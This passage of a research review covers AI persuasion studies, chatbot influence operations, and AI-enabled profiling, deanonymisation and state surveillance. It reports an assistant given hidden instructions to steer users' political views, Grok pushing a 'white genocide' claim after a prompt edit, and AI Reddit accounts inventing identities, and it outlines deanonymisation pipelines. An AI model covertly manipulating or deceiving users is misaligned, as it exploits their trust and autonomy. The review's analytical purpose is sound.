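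Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up, and calculate that better-matched advertisements would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. But they count anyone who rates an advertisement above the middle of a five-point scale as persuaded, and a voter can find an advertisement convincing and still vote the other way.

### The 81 per cent figure

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, each arguing a randomly assigned side. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these data had 81.2 per cent higher odds of bringing people closer to its side than a human opponent without them. Those odds, 1.81 to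 1, mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time when the two were not equally persuasive.

This comparison changes both the debater and whether the debater had personal data. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were still 21.9 per cent higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's odds were about 49 per cent higher with the data than without it (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49), and the original article called this difference statistically significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reports that this was a calculation error and that the difference is not significant (P = 0.07), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data can beat ordinary people in a short debate, but it doesn't establish that the data made the difference.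 Human debaters who received the data did no better than those who didn't.

Later papers have described this comparison less precisely. Dalmiere and colleagues, for example, cite the 81.2 per cent as the increase in the odds of persuasion from personalisation, and used it to set their sample size. In their own experiment, texts personalised by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did.

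### Why the studies disagree

The measured effect of personalising a message depends on what researchers compare it with. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four issues. Messages tailored to the reader moved opinion by 4.8 points, messages tailored to a different sort of person by 3.1, and messages for a general audience by 6.2. Personalisation therefore looks 1.7 points better than messages tailored to someone else and 1.4 points worse than general ones, although neither difference was statistically significant.

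Some of the most favourable results come from comparing tailored messages with mismatched ones, which is the easier test. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) first showed people pairs of iPhone advertisements that ChatGPT had written for opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. Extraverts tended to prefer the extraverted version, even when they knew that an AI had tailored it. This shows that a model can write for a personality, but not that a tailored advertisement works better than a good one written for everyone.

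Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that targeting advertisements helped even against a demanding baseline. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first tested many video advertisements on more than 23,000 people, then compared targeted advertisements with the single best one. Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70 per cent more effective, but adding further characteristics gave no extra benefit. The advantage varied between the two policies they tested, and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

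A chatbot with no personal data about a listener can still respond to the doubts the listener types. The 0.43-point gain in the British study is therefore only what personal data adds to a conversation that is already partly personalized. Personal data may help more in a short debate. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, too few to persuade anyone with a large number of facts, so its choice of argument may have mattered more.

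Studies of AI persuasion measure different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven suitable studies, and their measures ranged from changes of attitude to ratings of how effective a message seemed. Consumer researchers often ask which advertisement people prefer. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that when both advertisements suited the reader's personality, people chose AI-written ones over human ones by 51.1 to 48.9 per cent, a statistical tie. When the advertisements used general appeals such as authority or scarcity, people chose the AI-written ones by 59.1 to 40.9 per cent. Both results compare AI with human writers, so neither measures what personal data adds.

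In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested charity appeals with real money, though participants had only a ten-cent bonus to keep or donate. AI-written appeals raised slightly more than human ones. Personalisation helped in one of the two experiments, and in the other, appeals tailored to a different type of person than the reader did worse.

*Kind of data.* It is hard to tell from a person's age and party why they oppose, say, sanctions on China. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what demographic groups believe, or reduce them to stereotypes that put readers off. Records of behaviour may be more useful, but companies have far more data on shopping than on politics. David Rand, who worked on both the British study and Tappin's, told MIT News that Facebook can see whether someone bought a product and use that to improve its targeting,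 but that reliable data on how people voted are much harder to get.

These differences mean that the effects could be larger than any yet measured in political conversations. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their null result does not show personalisation to be ineffective, and that better models or methods may succeed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the evidence as divided, with several large studies finding that microtargeting adds little to strong general instructions.

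### How long the effects last

Many of these experiments, including those by Salvi, Chen and Dalmiere, measured opinions immediately after the debate, conversation or text. In the British study, some participants answered questions again a month after talking to GPT-4o, and 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained. In the election experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect lasted for more than a month.

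Conspiracy beliefs may change more durably. Caffier and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which personalised chatbot conversations weakened 2,190 believers' convictions by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted two months. None of these follow-ups shows what happens when the other side also has a chatbot, as it would in an election. A campaign that reached voters a month before polling day could expect to keep less than half of its initial gain, even if no opponent replied.

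## Persuasion outside the laboratory

Researchers paid the people in these experiments to talk to a chatbot. A campaign or government has to find its own audience, and the number of people it persuades is the product of three numbers:

people persuaded = people reached × share exposed to the argument × effect of an exposure

A laboratory experiment measures how an exposure affects people, and all or nearly all of its participants are exposed. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also tried to measure what share of people would be exposed outside the laboratory. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (0.9 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. In the researchers' survey experiment, a chatbot raised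 support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. If the chatbot had the same effect on the 73 people, the advertisement persuaded three or four of them (8,253 × 0.0088 × 0.05). If everyone who saw the offer had talked to the chatbot, it would have persuaded about 413 people.

Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertisements. That comparison depends heavily on their assumption that a chatbot would keep all of its effect in real life, while a video would keep only 1 per cent of the effect measured in a survey. They had asked 12 experts about videos and used the lowest answer. The median answer was 14 per cent, and at that rate a video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

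The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total effect usually depends more on how many people it reaches than on how persuasive it is, because reach varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but hardly any message is ten times as persuasive as an average one.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

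A company that owns a popular chatbot already reaches many people. It could use overt persuasion, which argues openly about an issue, but few users would ask for that. Stealth persuasion, which slips the argument into conversations about other things, seems more promising and more sinister. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared the two in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

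The researchers built an AI assistant with web search, voice and a phone version, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. In the stealth group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. Eight weeks later, as part of the final survey, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about basic income.

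Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

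In most conversations, the assistant had no opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. This raised the share to 60 per cent by the end, but basic income still came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations.

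Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assistant argue its assigned side. Dividing the overall effect by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD for people who heard the argument because of the experiment. Full exposure would have roughly doubled the effect, but it would still have been only a fifth as large as the open conversation's.

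People also heard much less about basic income in the stealth conversations. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open one. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would get to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

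Timing may also explain some of the gap, because the final survey measured the open argument's effect within minutes and the stealth effect up to eight weeks after an exposure. Among users who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was about 0.14 SD, though Velez and colleagues warn against reading that figure as causal. If the open argument's effect faded to about 40 per cent of its initial size in a month, as the effect of conversations did in the British experiments, it would also be about 0.14 SD, still twice the stealth effect among those exposed. The researchers had planned a later survey that would have measured this fading, but cancelled it because the first stealth effect was so small.

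The two models behind the assistant, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were capable of persuading people. In a separate test, one open conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations (SD) with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. When the researchers paid users to discuss social media with an assistant that had a similar hidden instruction to praise social media, the users' attitudes moved by 0.17 SD.

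Compared with users of the unmodified assistant, those in the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (each about 0.12 SD). Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would deter companies. The evidence for that is thin so far, since the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages.

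### How far the result generalises

The experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be. The researchers paid users $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. They also chose an issue that few Americans have firm views about and that can come up in everyday conversations about money. On their platform, 1.8 per cent of conversations were about economic problems, 0.3 per cent about immigration and 0.04 per cent about abortion. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's count of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent the user asked for a voting recommendation.

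A determined company could do more than the researchers did. They told the assistant to hold back and changed only its instructions. A developer could also train a model to persuade or give it slanted sources. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information. But a company whose chatbot argued harder would be easier to catch. Outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare the answers, and a bias across many subjects would give them more chances to notice it.

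The experiment also can't show what would happen if everyone's assistant leaned the same way. Users might repeat the arguments to friends, and newspapers might expose the scheme. The direct effect is uncertain too. Among 50 million voters, a shift of 1 point would change 500,000 answers, but the confidence interval runs from 800,000 away from the side the assistants favor to 1.85 million toward it. Effects in the upper part of that range could decide a close election, so the experiment provides weaker evidence against that outcome than against mass conversion.

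### Grok and "white genocide"

Someone with access to a chatbot's instructions has already made it push a political claim. For several hours on 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok told X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user, a baseball podcast, had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

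xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions, at about 3.15 that morning, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, SpaceDaily reported. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) noted.

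One edit therefore put a claim in front of Grok's users across X, without anyone having to buy advertisements or build an audience. No published study measured whether any of those users came to believe it. The claim was so out of place that people noticed at once. The stealth instructions in Velez's experiment were meant to prevent this, but they persuaded hardly anyone.

### State influence operations

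States have mostly used AI to write material that few people read. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, published in May 2024, described five, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It adds that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

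Anthropic described a more ambitious scheme in *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025). A commercial service ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for political clients in several countries. It used Claude to write posts and to decide when each persona should like, share or comment on someone else's. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

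Both reports measure activity and spread, which don't show whether an operation persuaded anyone, however many people it reached. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise cautions that reported cases don't show how effective AI influence is. Companies also see only how their own models are used, so an agency that runs an open model on its own computers would not appear in such reports.

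Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that gathers social media data, builds psychological profiles of individuals, writes messages tailored to them and posts these through lifelike fake accounts. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University wrote about the documents in The New York Times in August 2025. GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied that it had built a bot network or worked on elections.

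The profiles are good evidence of what GoLaxy collected and wanted to do, but the documents are weak evidence that it influenced anyone. GoLaxy had as much reason to exaggerate as Cambridge Analytica had, and Goldstein and Benson reported no measured change in anyone's opinions.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich measured AI's persuasive effect on people who didn't know they were in a study. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. For several months from late 2024, the researchers used AI-run accounts to comment there without telling the forum's members.

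*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the accounts performed at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In a draft, the Zurich team reported that the accounts' success rate was three to six times that of human commenters, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers faced an outcry and dropped their plans to publish.

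Some of the accounts' advantage came from lying. They posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. An honest human commenter can't invent a life story to suit each argument, so the comparison does not isolate skill at arguing. Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who misuse AI will lie too. That is a fair point about the danger, but the experiment does not show how persuasive an honest model would have been.

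The forum also removes the usual obstacle of getting people to read the arguments, because its members ask for counterarguments and nearly always read the replies. A delta records only what someone was willing to say in public that day, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. The result shows that AI can change minds on a real website among people who have invited others to change their views.

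### Campaign chatbots in 2026

American campaigns have texted voters who had not signed up for anything and invited them to chat with AI. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided and offered them a "virtual assistant" to answer questions about Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. More than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or about 0.9 per cent, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

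Taylor won easily, but the report gives no estimate of the assistant's effect. If each reply led to a conversation and each conversation raised support by 5 points, the effort would have gained her about 500 votes. At 20 points, near the best laboratory results, it would have gained her about 2,000. A gain of 500 votes is less than 0.05 percentage points among everyone who received a text, far too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

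More campaigns used such tools before the November midterms. A person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). One vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, but also that its 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 per cent. Both figures could be true if the company texted people several times, or if many responses were requests to stop. Tadepalli notes that another campaign reported a response rate of 1.7 per cent.

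Campaigns also use the bots to record what each voter cares about and to shape later messages. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", said in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he adopted one to make voters feel listened to. For that purpose, a 1 per cent response may be worth having, since 10,000 conversations are more than most volunteers could hold.

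Other campaigns tried to influence the chatbots that voters already use. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, built a system called CampSight to do this. The group's chief technology officer, Jordan Haines, claims that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). Campaigns don't need to send cold texts with this approach because voters start the conversation, but few voters do so if Anthropic's figures are typical. Haines's claim also doesn't address whether the chatbots' answers change votes.

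Tadepalli looks for an effect in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans responsible for about 90 per cent, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a small one, since polls miss for many reasons and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Most of the money also paid for ordinary one-way advertising made with AI, which is a poor test of how well chatbots can persuade.

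### AI personas and the limits of attention

Worries about AI persuasion often involve more than a single chatbot. In RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, Matt Freear argues that AI can analyse an audience, write for it and distribute the results, tasks that communications firms used to divide among themselves. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2026) describes networks of AI personas that keep stable identities, remember past exchanges, join real communities and adjust their tactics together.

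Such a network could influence people without winning any arguments, because people judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think. Fifty apparent neighbours who all oppose a new law might sway someone whom no single message would. A few hundred personas could also help a post reach real users by replying to it and sharing it. Earlier bot networks could do some of this, but people had to write the scripts, and repeated wording revealed that the accounts were fake.

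Critics reply that attention is scarce. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is harder. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be very hard to get people even to engage with political chatbots. Tadepalli makes the same argument about the hundreds of fake accounts that a Midas Project investigation found opposing limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China. He doubts that a post from an unknown account changed anyone's mind, but he offers no measurement either.

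Better models do not remove this limit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, according to Tadepalli. It also raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers, Linch reports, though from donations of less than a pound. Elite debaters matched the AI only after they were coached and the AI was limited to messages as short as theirs. But if 1 per cent of voters reply to a text, doubling a chatbot's effect from 5 points to 10 would add one persuaded voter for every 2,000 people texted. Keeping the effect at 5 points and raising the response rate to 10 per cent would add nine.

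The reply is therefore strong for anonymous accounts and unsolicited texts, and it fits the low response rates in Wisconsin and elsewhere. It is weaker for a persona that has spent a year in a gardening group before mentioning politics, because the group's members already read its posts. No published experiment has measured how a network of such personas affects a community's opinions. The owner of a large platform or chatbot also already has users' attention, and can choose what they see or change the model's answers.

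## How AI turns scattered data into knowledge about a person

A profile like the ones GoLaxy compiled on American politicians is built from material created for other purposes, such as photographs, phone recordings, purchases and posts under a nickname. Software first recognises a face or voice and attaches a name to it. It then matches records from different places that concern the same person, and infers traits the person never stated. Finally, a language model summarises the results and answers questions in plain language, such as which people on file recently lost a job. A wrong match can put a stranger's debts in someone's file, and the debts will then appear in the summary, worded as fluently as the true entries.

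### Recognising faces and voices

Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers. It is trained so that photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people do not. To compare two faces, the software scores how similar their lists are and reports a match if the score passes a cutoff. Voice recognition does much the same with recordings.

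Checking a traveller against her passport photo takes one comparison. Identifying an unknown face from a gallery of millions is harder, because every extra face could be a lookalike. Speed is no longer an obstacle. ROC (2025), an American vendor, reports searching 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition systems on private collections of photographs, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results. In early 2025 the best system searched 1.6 million mugshots and missed a correct match about once in 2,000 searches. With the same cutoff for declaring a match, it wrongly matched about 1 in 300 people who were not in the collection. NIST has found that errors roughly halve every two years. But a leading system still misses about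 1 match in 30 when it compares a picture from a kiosk camera with a collection of visa photos.

Face matching is even less reliable on surveillance footage, and nobody has a large labelled collection of such footage to measure how much less. Police in the United States jailed Christopher Gatlin for 17 months after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden, hooded face. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the country, but that count can't be turned into an error rate.

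The rate of missed matches differs little between demographic groups, but the rate of false matches differs greatly. Among the ten best systems in March 2025, the average false-match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. The top system wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, against once in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

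If the 23-fold gap carried over to a camera scanning a crowd of nine Eastern Europeans for every West African, West Africans would make up a tenth of the crowd and about 72 per cent of the false matches (0.1 × 23 = 2.3, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9).

The most extreme ratios are unreliable because they divide one small, noisy number by another, and because mislabelled photographs may be more common in some countries' data. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the federation that his company finds a gap of about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice. He has a commercial interest in a low figure, but the cameras and lighting used for NIST's photographs also differ by country. Some developers have greatly narrowed the gap in successive versions while others have widened it, so it does not automatically disappear as accuracy improves.

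### Inferring what people did not state

Attribute inference means using what a person wrote or did to deduce facts they did not state. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known example in which someone complains online about waiting to make a "hook turn", mentions the price of "34d" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The turn is a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, the bra size suggests a woman, and the television series suggests she is 45 to 50.

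*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that language models could infer personal traits from people's online posts on a large scale. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the study used 520 Reddit profiles that people had labelled with eight traits, including income, birthplace and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6 per cent of the time. The best models had the right answer among their top three guesses about 95 per cent of the time, at a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and 240 times faster.

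Newer figures look only slightly better. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on the same eight traits for 269 invented users, and all three were right 87 to 89 per cent of the time. On real Reddit users, the simplest method inferred age and sex correctly in 95 per cent of the cases that all three methods could complete. However, every method ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the results are weak evidence of what today's models can do. The scoring was also lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

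*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on more text tend to infer traits better, but these models also differ in other ways.

Inference scores differ widely between traits, which averages don't show. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), 90 per cent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's inferences about which languages a user spoke scored highly, compared with 67 per cent for where the user lived and 45 per cent for family make-up.

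Conversations with chatbots also reveal a lot about people. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested a model on 240 synthetic conversations. The model inferred an average of nine traits from each, and its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time. For how often people received emotional support, it was right only 39.6 per cent of the time. Clinicians, advertisers or interrogators might care most about that answer.

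### Linking anonymous accounts to names

Two records that share a phone number are easy to match. If they don't share one, a combination of ordinary facts can link them. Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that postcode, date of birth and sex could single out 87 per cent of Americans. Narayanan and Shmatikov later linked anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers. Their method needed structured data, so it could do little with years of free-form forum posts.

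In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to remove that limit. De-anonymisation means linking an anonymous account or record to a named person. The researchers tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the right answers because the owners had linked to LinkedIn from their forum profiles. Before the test, the researchers removed these links and other direct identifiers.

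A model first summarised what each account revealed. Software converted the summaries into lists of numbers and used them to find the 100 forum accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. A cheap model then picked the most likely match or declined to choose, and a more capable model checked the pair and stated its confidence. The researchers could discard guesses below any confidence level they chose.

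Precision is the share of the system's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of all findable people whom it correctly matches. At 99 per cent precision, the new system's recall was 45.1 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent without its reasoning steps and 0.1 per cent for an adaptation of the Netflix method. Recall fell only gradually as the pool grew. At 90 per cent precision, it was 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent with 89,000. Extending that trend to a million candidates gives roughly 45 per cent, though nobody has tested this.

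People who advertise their LinkedIn page are easier to find than people who are hiding. Results were also far weaker for accounts that revealed less. When the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two accounts and tried to match the two among 9,781 candidates, recall was only 2.8 per cent at 99 per cent precision. At 90 per cent precision, recall was 3 per cent for users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48 per cent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

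The newest models can sometimes identify an author without a list of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It also named the account behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier.

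The model can do this only for people whose writing was probably in its training data. It identified who wrote 69 per cent of comments by users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the past year, but 2 per cent of those by users with none. Most people have published little under their own names, so this method first exposes academics, authors and people who post often. More computing effort exposes more people. On accounts the model rated "a little familiar", its accuracy rose from 8 per cent at the lowest effort to 38 per cent at the highest.

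An investigator can also let the model search the web. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 synthetic interviews around real people's public details, and the best systems identified 47 to 48 per cent of the subjects. When the right name appeared in a system's search results but the system did not choose it, it named a specific wrong person 82 per cent of the time. Those errors affect people who had nothing to do with the text. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that models can also identify people during tasks that never mention doing so.

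### Defences that researchers have tried

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one system had already identified. The table gives the average share of these interviews that twelve systems identified.

| Defence | Share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Mask names and paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Remove phrases that a trained model marks as risky | 35.1% |
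| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instruct the searching model to respect privacy | 21.6% |

Masking names is common practice, but it leaves in place the combination of job, project and date that identifies someone. False details work better but make the document untrue, and some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. The privacy instruction scores best in the table but would help least against a determined attacker, who would leave it out. Even with the instruction, in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the system had already found it.

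Paraphrasing also helps only partly against models that recognise an author. Desai and colleagues found that it cut Opus 5.5's success on Reddit comments from 17 to 10 per cent. Deleting a few posts may work better against attribute inference, since the posts that supported a correct guess in Khan's study were typically about 3 per cent of a user's history. But deletion can't remove copies that others have made or change models already trained on the posts.

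AI companies could make their models refuse such requests, but the models in Desai's tests rarely did. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals would stop a careful attacker, because each step of their method looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking. Companies also have no control over what people do with open models run on their own computers.

### Writing the file, and what reading costs

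Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how well software can compile a file on a person. They investigated 30 computer scientists who had consented, starting from only a name and an employer. The program searched the web, extracted facts, used them to write new searches, and replaced old entries when it found better evidence. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected an average of 96 facts per person, of which 93 per cent were right. Human experts found 15, all correct. The researchers put the program's cost at under $3 a person.

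At that accuracy, a typical file contains about seven false statements, and a reader cannot tell them from the other 89 by the text alone. The researchers chose computer scientists partly because their public records are unusually complete.

An agency or company that already holds people's messages still has to read them. Suppose one million people each write 10,000 words a month, for a total of 10 billion words. At 250 words a minute, human readers would need about 667,000 hours to read them all. That would take nearly 4,200 full-time staff, each working 160 hours a month.

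Desai and colleagues give a current price for a similar job. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 to assess 1,000 documents averaging 751 words, or about $36 per million words. At that rate, assessing 10 billion words a month would cost about $360,000, or 36 cents for each of a million people. Paying human readers $20 an hour to do the same work would cost $13.3 million, about 37 times as much.

The price is for judging whether AI wrote a text, so it is only a guide to the cost of profiling. Profiling would cost more if it needed longer answers, and less if a cheap model discarded irrelevant messages first. In either case, the cost of reading no longer forces an organisation with a few hundred thousand dollars a month to choose whose messages to read, as it once forced agencies to do.

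### Searching everyone for a few suspects

A rare kind of person is hard to find even when an agency can read everyone's messages. The base rate is the share of a population that has the property being searched for. Suppose an agency searches 10 million people for 1,000 real suspects, using a test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both suspects and innocent people.

- Of the 1,000 suspects, it flags 990.
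- Of the 9,999,000 innocent people, it wrongly flags 1 per cent, or 99,990.

Of 100,980 flags, 990 are correct, or about 1 in 100. The test is as accurate as claimed, but there are so many innocent people that the 1 per cent it wrongly flags far outnumber the suspects.

Better models can improve these odds. If the test were right 99.9 per cent of the time, about 1 flag in 11 would be correct, and at 99.99 per cent, 1 in 2. AI also makes a second check affordable. Reading 10,000 words by each flagged person would take staff about 67,000 hours, but a model could do it for roughly $36,000 in total at the price above. If the second check were also 99 per cent accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 980 suspects and 1,000 innocent people would still be flagged.

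The first model will flag a novelist who researches bombs, and the second probably will too if it analyzes the same messages. A second check helps much more if it uses different evidence, such as travel records that show the person was elsewhere.

It is also hard to know whether a matching method is accurate enough. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could keep 90 per cent precision and 9 per cent recall even if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match to find. Among a million accounts, it would then find 9 of the 100 real matches and make about one false match. But they tested it on only about 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if it made no mistakes on those, its true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would produce about 600 false matches alongside the 9 real ones. An agency looking for rare suspects would need to test its method on a very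 large number of people it knows to be innocent before it could trust its accuracy figures.

Venkatasubramanian argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that predictions describe groups rather than individuals. More accurate software would not resolve this objection, which applies more to forecasts than to identification. More evidence can settle whether an account belongs to a certain man, but whether he will commit a crime next year may depend on things that have not happened yet.

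## State surveillance systems in use

Officials in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, have detained people based on such forecasts. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the best documented system of its kind, to decide whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how it works. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app.

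### The Xinjiang platform

The platform appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. Some of the data comes from checkpoints, face-recognition cameras, electricity-use records and "wifi sniffers", which log the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Officials enter more details during home visits, including the colour of a car and a person's height in centimetres. The software links all this to each person's national identity number.

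It then flags anyone who departs from what the authorities consider normal. It can flag someone for using another person's phone, using more electricity than usual, leaving their home district without police permission or having a relative with a new phone number. The app also treats 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. A programmer could write most of these triggers as simple rules. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, so nobody outside knows how much of its output comes from machine learning.

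Police officers and other officials receive the flags as tasks in the app. They question the flagged person, check the person's phone and file a report, and the app scores them on how well they do this. The platform also sends warnings to checkpoints and generates lists of people for officials to consider detaining. Official documents state that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", which gives officials little reason to dismiss a flag.

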